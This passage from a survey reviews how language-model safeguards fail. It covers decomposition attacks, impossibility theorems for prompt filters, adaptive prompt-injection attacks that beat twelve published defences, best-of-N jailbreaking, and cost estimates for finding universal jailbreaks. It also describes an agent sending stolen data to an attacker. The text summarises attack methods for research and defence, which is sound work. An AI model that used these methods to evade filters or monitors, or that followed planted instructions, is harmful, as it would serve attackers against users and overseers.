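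Brown and colleagues tested how much a user's history helps a classifier. Llama Guard 3, an open safeguard classifier from Meta, read one request at a time and had an AUC of 0.60 on decomposed requests, slightly better than guessing. After training on examples of the same attack, it reached 0.76. They then collected up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history and had a model judge them together. This raised the trained Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86.

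Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, because an attacker can push the recent ones out of view with harmless questions. But harmless filler still caused many more false alarms in every version of the defence.

An account monitor also has to identify which requests come from the same person. An attacker can open several accounts, or divide the work among several companies so that none of them sees the whole task. She may also do the most incriminating step on her own computer, for example by running Llama to add the security hole. Identity checks make it harder to open new accounts, and companies could share warnings, but nobody can monitor a model that runs offline.

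Monitoring should work better when the whole harmful task happens inside the monitored system, as it does when an agent carries it out. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 records of agents at work and tested 17 monitoring set-ups on them. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on prompt injections. Monitors that judged the text the agent received had an AUC of only 0.52 on prompt injections. A planted request to forward a file can look ordinary, but the act of forwarding it stands out when the agent's owner had asked for something else.

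These scores give credit for an alarm at any point, even after the damage is done. In one of the records, an agent drafts an email meant to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would be too late to prevent the theft, while stopping the agent at message 1 would mean blocking a lot of innocent work. Pramod and colleagues therefore added a measure that counts a first alarm only if it came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the agent completed the harmful goal. By that measure, every monitor did poorly on decomposition attacks. The good AUC scores show that the monitors could recognise a harmful record, but they seldom show that the monitors could have intervened at the right time.

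A language model simulated the agents and their tools, and all the injections used one well-known style of attack. Pramod and colleagues expect real attackers to be more inventive, so benchmark results probably overstate actual safety.

### Messages that a weaker filter cannot read

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that sometimes no filter on prompts could tell harmful requests from harmless ones unless it did about as much computation as the model. When the requests merely look alike, a better filter might still tell them apart.

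Ball and colleagues' main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that a sender can seal quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation. If the model can do that much computation and the filter can't, only the model can read a sealed request. Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker can also disguise the sealed request as an ordinary prompt, so well that no sufficiently fast filter can tell the difference. This defeats the strategy that worked against undecidability, which was to block any prompt the filter can't analyze. The disguised prompts look like ones it can analyze, so to block them it would have to block innocent prompts too.

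The theorem assumes that such cryptographic puzzles exist and have no shortcut, which most experts would accept. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a harmful one among them, which is surely true. Its assumptions about the model and the filter are more open to doubt.

The theorem establishes only that at least one language model has this weakness. The model in the proof recognises disguised messages, opens them and acts on what it finds, because Ball and colleagues designed it that way. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often come before real attacks. Their example is a flaw that once seemed a theoretical curiosity and cost users of the Ethereum blockchain more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence that today's models behave like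 the one in the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) described the argument as showing that systems like ChatGPT "can never be completely safe", which is a much stronger claim than the theorem proves.

The premise that the filter is weaker than the model fits current practice better. A company runs its filter on every message, so it has good reason to make the filter small and fast. According to *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), deployed filters have to work within tighter limits than the models they protect, because otherwise the company could use the filter as its main model. Ball and colleagues make the same argument and add that someone would have to make sure such a powerful filter was itself safe.

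But companies use weaker filters to save money, and they could choose otherwise. A company could use a second copy of its best model as the filter, which would roughly double the cost of each answer, or more if the filter reasons at length. The second copy wouldn't be redundant, because its only job would be to judge the request. The theorem would no longer apply, though safety still wouldn't be guaranteed, because the second copy might share the first's blind spots. The company couldn't save money by using the strong filter only on prompts flagged by a cheaper one, because disguised prompts would look no more suspicious than any others.

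The company can also filter the model's answers. In the main theorem, the model reads a hidden request but replies in plain words, so this filter could catch the reply unless the request also asked for a coded one. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about answer filters, which holds even for filters more powerful than the model. In that theorem, the harm is hidden in the answer, where nobody can find it in a feasible amount of time, and it appears only when somebody acts on the answer. The theorem might apply to a business plan with consequences that no reviewer could foresee, but it doesn't apply to a jailbreak that asks for a recipe, because the attacker has to be able to read the recipe.

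Other theorems in the paper cover much stronger prompt filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a published key. A model could do this if someone had tampered with its training.

Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment has to be part of the model and can't be left to an external filter. Their theorems support that conclusion for developers who don't trust the model and insist on a filter that uses less compute than the model. The theorems don't rule out two other safeguards. A model that can decode a request the filter can't read can also decide whether to refuse it, and a monitor with access to the model's internal vectors could use the computation the model has already done.

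### A defence that rewrites prompts

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it. Ball and colleagues show that an attacker can get past a rewriter if her hidden message survives the permitted edits, as a good watermark would. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, claim a broader limit that needs no cryptography. They prove that a rewriting defence can't have all three of these properties:

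- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that every prompt is safe after rewriting.

In a simple case of the argument, each prompt is a number x between 0 and 1, with risk f(x) = x. A prompt is safe if its risk is below 0.5. The defence D turns prompt x into prompt D(x) and must leave safe prompts unchanged, so D(0.4) = 0.4, D(0.49) = 0.49 and D(0.499) = 0.499. Safe prompts can be as close to 0.5 as we like, so D(0.5) must also equal 0.5 because D is continuous. The prompt at 0.5 therefore keeps a risk of 0.5, which isn't below the threshold, so the defence is incomplete.

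That failure can be limited to a single prompt. For example, a defence could leave prompts with a risk below 0.5 alone and turn any other prompt, with risk x, into one with risk 1 − x, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4. This defence is continuous, changes no safe prompt, and makes every prompt safe except the one at exactly 0.5, which stays at the threshold. If real harm starts at 0.5, the developer can set the threshold at 0.49 instead. The riskiest output then has a risk of 0.49, and the only downside is that the defence unnecessarily rewrites some prompts between 0.49 and 0.5.

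To get prompts that stay clearly unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues add the condition

G > ℓ(K + 1).

G is how steeply the risk rises at the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts, in the steepest direction. K is the largest factor by which the defence can stretch the distance between two prompts. ℓ is the most that the risk can change per unit of distance when the defence moves a prompt. Suppose G is 5, and K and ℓ are both 1. If the defence leaves a boundary point unchanged, a prompt 0.01 beyond that point in the steepest direction has a risk 0.05 above the threshold. The defence can lower that risk by at most ℓ × (K + 1) × 0.01 = 0.02, so the prompt stays at least 0.03 above the threshold, and prompts close to it also stay above the threshold.

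On the line, a defence that moves any prompt can never meet this condition. The risk changes by exactly one unit per unit of distance, so G and ℓ are both 1. K is at least 1, because the defence leaves safe prompts where they are. The condition would therefore require 1 to be greater than 2. The condition can hold only if there are more dimensions and the defence moves prompts in a direction that does little to reduce their risk, so it partly describes a bad defence.

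Bhatt and colleagues estimate that, with the values used above, Llama 3 8B meets the condition under an imaginary defence that moves each prompt to the nearest safe one. By definition, such a defence leaves no prompt above the threshold, so it can't meet the condition. At least one of the estimates must therefore be wrong.

Their tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo are also weak support. They placed prompts on a grid according to how indirect the wording was and how strongly it appealed to authority, and 66 of the 82 positions they filled were unsafe. Only one defence that moved prompts met the condition, and they had designed it to move them almost at right angles (89.5 degrees) to the direction that lowers risk fastest. The theorem predicted that three positions would remain unsafe, and those three were among the 68 that were unsafe under this defence. Defences that moved prompts directly to safer positions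 left fewer unsafe as their reach increased, and eventually none. Those defences weren't continuous, so they don't contradict the theorem, but a developer would prefer them.

A computer has checked the proofs, so the mathematics is probably sound, but the theorems assume a continuous defence, and developers usually have no reason to want one. Bhatt and colleagues list several safeguards that the theorems don't cover. A hard refusal passes a prompt with a risk of 0.499 and replaces one at 0.5 with something harmless, which breaks continuity but keeps the other two properties. A filter on answers isn't covered because it doesn't rewrite prompts. Training changes the risk f itself, and may leave no prompt above the threshold. In their data, GPT-5 mini's risk never went above 0.5, so the theorems didn't rule out any defence at that threshold.

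Real prompts are also strings of separate tokens, with no continuous path from one prompt to another. In Bhatt and colleagues' version of the result for this case, a defence that makes everything safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every dangerous prompt with the same request to refuse does this, and it loses nothing the developer wanted to keep, provided the software has logged the original.

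The paper presents the trilemma as a result about prompt injection, but the risk in its proof depends only on the text, not on who wrote it.

### Which safeguards each result covers

The results apply to different parts of a real system:

| Safeguard | Results that apply |
|---|---|
| Small, fast filter on prompts | Disguised prompts, if the model can do far more computation than the filter and acts on what it finds; decomposition |
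| Filter on answers alone | Coded answers, if the model can be given a code; harm that nobody can recognise in advance; decomposition |
| Filter that reads prompts and answers together | Undecidability, in the weak sense that it must refuse some harmless programs; decomposition |
| Software that rewrites prompts | The trilemma, if the rewriting is continuous; disguised messages that survive editing |
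| Monitor of a whole account | Decomposition across several accounts, companies or offline models |
| Refusal training | Decomposition |

The decomposition result is the only one that applies so widely, and it doesn't involve a jailbreak. A developer can avoid the limits in the others by using a stronger filter, combining filters or refusing more often, so none of them proves that a filter must miss some jailbreaks.

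Real filters mostly fail because they have to estimate the risk of a request. Suppose the true risk of a prompt is a number from 0 to 1, harm starts at 0.5, and the filter's estimate can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. To catch every harmful prompt, the filter must refuse any prompt with an estimate of 0.4 or more, which can include harmless prompts with a true risk of only 0.3. If it refuses only at 0.5 or more, it will miss some prompts with a true risk of almost 0.6. Ordinary users will seldom write such a prompt by accident, but an attacker can keep rewording her request until she finds one.

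## Why published defences fail against attackers who adapt

Most published tests of defences don't let the attacker reword anything. Researchers take a list of attacks that worked on earlier models, run them against the defended model and report how many succeed. This static testing measures how well a defence stops those particular attacks. In adaptive testing, the attacker can change them.

Static and adaptive tests can give very different results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. The static attack, a standard planted instruction, never worked, but an adaptive attacker succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A defence that did nothing would therefore have got a perfect score on this model if it had been tested only against the static attack.

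### The precedent of image classifiers

Defences for image classifiers had failed in the same way years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and bypassed seven.

Those seven defences had mostly disrupted the attacker's search. An attack on an image follows the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless without making the classifier more reliable. Rounding each pixel to one of a few levels, for example, removes the gradient in the same way as rounding sound to audio tokens. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says a defence can also change the picture at random, so that the gradient differs on every run, or pass it through so many steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes. In all these cases, the images that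 fool the classifier still exist. An attacker can find them by using a smooth approximation of the rounding step, or by averaging the gradient over many random runs.

Designers responded by attacking their own defences before publishing them, but this didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that each defence needs an attack tailored to it by hand. A designer who reports an adaptive test may therefore have missed the attack that works.

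A few defences for images did survive, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names two kinds. Adversarial training still works against the kind of attack used in the training, but it makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, but that size is typically smaller than what people can notice. Neither kind carries over easily to language models, because an attacker who rewords an email isn't limited to small changes.

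### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, applied this lesson to language models. They chose twelve well-known defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Each attack repeats a loop of proposing texts, scoring how well each one works, and using the best to propose more. They ran this loop in four ways.

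- A gradient attack used the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. They found this method unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write attacks. For each target, the model held 32 separate sessions of five attempts, saw the output and score after each attempt, and then had its weights updated.
- A search attack had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the most promising texts, eight at a time, while another model scored the results from 1 to 10. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
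- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text.

Three of the defences rely on prompts. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Static attacks on these two succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure overstates how well spotlighting works, because it comes from a model that already had another defence trained into it. On plain Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack worked 28% of the time with spotlighting and 30% without it. The third defence, RPO, uses a computer search to find a prompt that protects against jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack beat it 98% of the time, and the gradient attack 96%.

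Another three defences train the model to resist examples of attacks, but attackers found other attacks that worked. The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case tested, usually with text that imitated a system-level instruction. It also beat circuit breaking, a defence against jailbreaks, on 100% of requests. Static attacks on agents reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

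Four more defences are filters that look for injections. The search attack, which used each filter's confidence score as feedback, got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor at least 90% of the time, and PIGuard 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like notes about routine office procedure, such as a note that the company logs every calendar change by deleting a certain file. A filter can't block such notes without also blocking many legitimate ones.

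The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of an injection. The reinforcement-learning attack found wording that left the secret word intact but still changed the task, and the main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, MELON flags them as coming from the planted text. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. When the attacker knew, the search soon found instructions that applied only if the agent was not writing a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

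For eight of the set-ups, Nasr and colleagues give detailed results on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the simulated office and travel tasks described earlier:

| Added defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
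| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks completed. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard each stopped roughly a third of the attacks that had succeeded without them, which is less bleak than the study's headline result. Nasr and colleagues believe that attackers with a bigger budget would break these combinations too, which is likely, but they didn't test it.

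People did better than the programs. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. That comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

### What the twelve failures leave open

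The study tested most defences one at a time, but a large company might combine more than two in a product. Nasr and colleagues write that adding more filters didn't stop their attacks, but they give detailed figures only for MetaSecAlign paired with one other defence. The search beat the pairing with MELON 84% of the time and the pairing with PIGuard 64% of the time.

The attackers also had generous resources, because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how difficult it was to break. Yet the search seldom needed its full budget. Successful searches took a median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Information may have mattered more than the number of attempts. A stranger who emails somebody else's mail assistant can't see its filter's confidence scores or the assistant's reasoning, unless she practises on her own copy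 first.

These twelve failures also don't prove that every other defence would fail, because the twelve were not a random sample. Most of them try to influence how a model reads hostile text or to recognise that text by its content. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of those scenarios. The study does establish that a low attack success rate on a static test is almost no evidence of security. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had similar results in 2025, when they tested eight defences against indirect injection and got past every one more than half the time.

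### A hundred attempts at one per cent

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and over a 99% chance in 500.

This is correct if the chance is 1% on every attempt. But a reported rate of 1% is usually an average over many requests, some much harder than others. Suppose one request in ten succeeds 10% of the time and the other nine succeed 0.01% of the time. The average is about 1%. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all of the easy ones but hardly any of the hard ones. The total is about 11%, not the 63% that the simple calculation predicts. After 10,000 attempts at each, the total is about 67%, while the simple calculation predicts nearly 100%.

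In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on that year's models. Their program takes a forbidden request and makes random changes that leave it readable, such as odd capitals and scrambled letters. It sends one version after another until the model complies. It also varies the font, colour and position of requests written in images, and the speed, pitch and background noise of spoken ones.

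The program jailbroke GPT-4o on 89% of 159 typed requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78%, trying up to 10,000 versions of each request. When asked once in plain words, Sonnet had complied with only 0.6%. With up to 7,200 versions of each request, the program jailbroke GPT-4o on 56% of requests given as images and its voice version on about 71% of spoken requests. Trying 100 versions per request was enough to jailbreak GPT-4o on half of them and cost only $9.

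If every request to Sonnet had had the same 0.6% chance on each attempt, 10,000 attempts would have broken essentially all of them, but 22% held out. Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed a power law in text, images and audio:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model and kind of input. GPT-4o's two text results, 50% after 100 attempts and 89% after 10,000, correspond to a b of about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides −log(ASR) by about 2.4, so 100,000 attempts would give about 95%. The gains shrink, but the formula has no ceiling below 100%. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues could predict the final rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

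Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the power law to a few requests with extremely low success rates. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the simple calculation predicts. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because attempts on the hardest ones keep failing long after the others have succeeded. Llama 3 8B had no such group of hard requests, since the attack broke it on every one, and the attack's success rate rose faster than any power law.

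The same requests also tend to be hard on different models. The rank correlation of difficulty was 0.6–0.8 between most pairs of models, so an attacker who fails on one model should expect more trouble than average with the same request on another. When Hughes and colleagues resent text versions that had succeeded, only about 30% of attempts worked. The first success was mostly luck, which is enough for an attacker who needs the answer only once.

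The exact curve is in dispute. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that b rises slowly as attempts accumulate, so the hardest requests succeed sooner than a power law predicts. His model has five parameters and treats each request as a barrier of a certain height. When fitted to at most 100 versions of each request, it correctly predicted the results for 10,000. He tested it on five small open language models, mostly by adding random noise to the embeddings, which a user of a commercial chatbot can't do. On either account, a request with any chance of success eventually succeeds. Neither account can show whether some requests have no chance, because a request that has failed 10,000 times may have a one-in-a-million chance or none.

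Attackers can also do more than try random variations. When Hughes and colleagues combined random variation with many-shot jailbreaking, the number of attempts needed to break Sonnet on 74% of requests fell from about 6,000 to 274.

### Defences tested since

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested defences against an attacker that learns from its failures in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They hid three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters turned off, and had a second copy of the model try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round and built each round on the best of the previous ones. It beat an input filter in round 39, a written ban on revealing secrets in round 49, delimiters in round 84, a declared ranking of instructions in round 247 and a sandwich of security rules in round 277. Scores stayed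 near zero for most of each run and then jumped in a single round, so a test of the sandwich that stopped after 2,700 attempts would have missed the break.

The only defence that held on its own was an output filter, ordinary software that blocks any answer containing a piece of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But that result was close to guaranteed, because they counted a leak only if the answer contained a secret, the assistant's name or a run of words copied exactly from the prompt, and the filter blocks those same answers. An answer that gave the secret in encoded form could pass the filter without being counted as a leak. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

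They also claim in their abstract that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but one of their results contradicts this. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 5,000 attacks extracted a few fragments of the prompt but, by the same scoring, no secret. Each defence alone had failed within 2,770 attacks. The combination might have failed after more attacks, but the result is a reason not to assume that combining weak defences adds no protection.

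In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe RETA, a defence that did better in their own tests. They argue that earlier defences fail because they check whether a text looks like an injection, and the attacker controls how it looks. RETA trains an agent to reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request. The training attacks come from a model rewarded for inventing new strategies as well as for succeeding.

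A retest of seven older defences on small models clearly shows what static tests miss. With no defence, about a third of both static and adaptive attacks succeeded against Qwen3-4B. PIGuard cut the static success rate to 3% but left the adaptive rate at 34%. RETA lowered the average adaptive rate to 2.9%, and the most successful of six adaptive attacks worked 7.5% of the time. With RETA, the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before.

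That 7.5% is 3 cases out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The attackers were also fairly weak. They succeeded on average 32% of the time against undefended Qwen3-4B and 14% against undefended Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded every time against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even without an attack, the two small models completed only 62% and 49% of their ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the models couldn't carry them out. RETA is promising, but nobody has yet tested it against a strong independent attacker.

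Other recent results also come mostly from designers testing their own work. *MINE* (2026) describes a defence that removes suspicious passages from documents. An attacker who knew the algorithm and planted two passages in each document succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of documents and 23.2% on another. *WARD* (2026) trains a filter for web agents against attackers that improve along with it, and reports that the filter caught nearly all attacks aimed at the filter itself. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) tries to break and rebuild a published jailbreak defence. It also reports that Schwinn and Geisler succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breaking after making only three changes to the attack used in its original evaluation.

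An attack may fail because the attacker is weak, not because the defence is strong. *RAISED* (2026) ran a published program that learns to write injections against the defended model. In most set-ups the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* left open whether the defence would withstand an adaptive attacker rather than report a success rate of zero, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

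The choice of attacker matters just as much when testing the newest models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing attack program broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' adaptive attacker broke 6 with 25 queries to the model. They then used Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, to attack several current models, including itself. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most robust defender, resisting 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries but only 66% when the attacker could use the full budget.

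## How much deployed safeguards have raised the cost of attack

Nobody has shown that any current model would withstand every attack. But a company deciding whether to release a model, or a user deciding whether to connect her mailbox to one, needs to know how much effort and money an attack takes, who could carry it out and which requests it would work on. By those measures, the best-protected products have improved a great deal since 2024, while others have improved much less.

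### Classifiers trained from written rules

A commercial chatbot can use several defences in a row. The best-known example is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic announced in early 2025 and deployed with Claude Opus 4 that May.

Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow or block. A language model uses the list to generate a large number of example requests and answers, both harmful and harmless, and rewrites many of them in other languages or in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the main model's answer as it is produced and can stop it partway through. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new training examples.

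Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an Anthropic prototype. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the forbidden questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, and used 23.7% more computation. The 3,000 hours of testing aren't evidence of this version's security, because Anthropic had tested it mainly with automated attacks. In February 2025, a participant in a public challenge found a universal jailbreak.

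The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), evaluates each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A first stage that needs little computation screens exchanges using the main model's internal vectors, and only suspicious ones go on to a classifier that needs more. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and about 40 times less computation than applying one large classifier to every exchange. Testers spent another 1,700 hours testing the system.

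Other safeguards work more slowly. In a 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic described more powerful classifiers that search past conversations for jailbreaks, so an attacker who succeeds may still lose the account. Government testers also look for weaknesses before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two agencies attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

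How much protection the layers add depends on what the attacker can observe. Suppose there are three layers, and she needs about ten tries to find wording that gets past any one of them. If she learns only whether the attempt worked, she may need around 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tries. If she can see which layer stopped her, she can work on them one at a time and may need only about 30, provided the three tricks still work in combination. Anthropic notifies users when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models. Honest users need that notice, but it also gives attackers some information about which layer stopped them.

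### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the safeguards of most leading developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it said its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Getting past the second's required a new technique and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

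Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. Seven hours is less than a day's work for a specialist, and once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, other people can use it until the developer blocks it. Still, a person who copies jailbreaks from an internet forum could have broken the first system but probably not the second.

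The institute found much less progress elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. A model that was hard to jailbreak on biology could be much easier to jailbreak on other subjects, partly because some classifiers cover only one kind of misuse. Open-weight models were the hardest to defend, because their users can switch off both the classifiers and the refusals.

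General ability made little difference to how well models resisted attack. Using results from a public competition, the institute compared models' resistance with their scores on a hard science exam and found that the scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). It attributes most of the rest to how much work each developer put into its defences.

In February 2026, researchers at the institute published an automated attack that succeeded against leading developers' classifiers. Automation can lower the cost of an attack by replacing some of an expert's hours with computing time, which is usually cheaper and easier to buy.

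### A price for each model

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has tried to measure the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, many from public forums and code repositories. The techniques include giving the model a persona, encoding the request and asking the model to fill gaps in an invented document. A program combined them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

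The researchers tried these on 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field. To save money, they first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it failed on more than half. The survivors faced 24 more requests, and then the full set. These are the results from June and July 2026:

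| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |

The $58 is an average over 63 jailbreaks, many of which resemble one another. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops after finding one. In the fields where they found any, the estimates were $102–206 for Grok 4.5 and $307–581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

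Someone with the expert's experience would spend less, because they could expect to succeed within the first few tries. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 3 in every 1,000 random combinations were universal, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000, and that a random search would need more than 330 combinations on average to find a universal one. They convert that number into dollars using the cost of each query. The conversion looks rough, because they give the same $14,200 for all twelve pairs of model and field in which they found no universal combination, although their formula depends on each model's prices.

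More importantly, the bound applies only to someone who combines these techniques at random. Timm and colleagues left out all attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they note can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Another method might cost less than $14,000. The UK institute's expert needed seven hours against an earlier system, which would have cost $2,100 at $300 an hour. The estimates also leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit. The failures of Grok and Gemini are therefore strong evidence that those models are vulnerable, but the zeros for Claude and GPT are much weaker evidence that they can resist attack.

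The automatic judges that scored the answers missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised. A jailbreak that worked on every request would have scored about 76%, just over the threshold, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The judges probably missed few successes against the two strongest models, since reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 random responses from two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were scientifically correct, though they had to be specific enough for an expert to assess.

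Biology was an exception to the general pattern, as the random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models. The technical results don't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the new model did no better or worse than the old one in the other four fields. Its developer had evidently improved protection only in biology.

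An attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to break, provided it is good enough for her purpose. If two models could both answer her question about explosives, the one that costs $14,000 to break protects nobody while the one that costs $164 is available. The UK institute also argues that a given level of ability gets cheaper to build every year, so unprotected models will eventually reach it. Safeguards on today's best models therefore mainly delay a dangerous ability becoming cheap and widely available, which is useful if other people use the time to prepare.

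The gap FAR.AI reported may already be narrowing. F5, which sells security products, ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its August security ranking (*Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not*, 2026). A later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 High third. F5 uses a different test, so its scores can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices, but the change suggests that a developer can catch up within a few months.

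### The jailbreak that took a model offline

In June 2026 a single jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a leading model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Three days later the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

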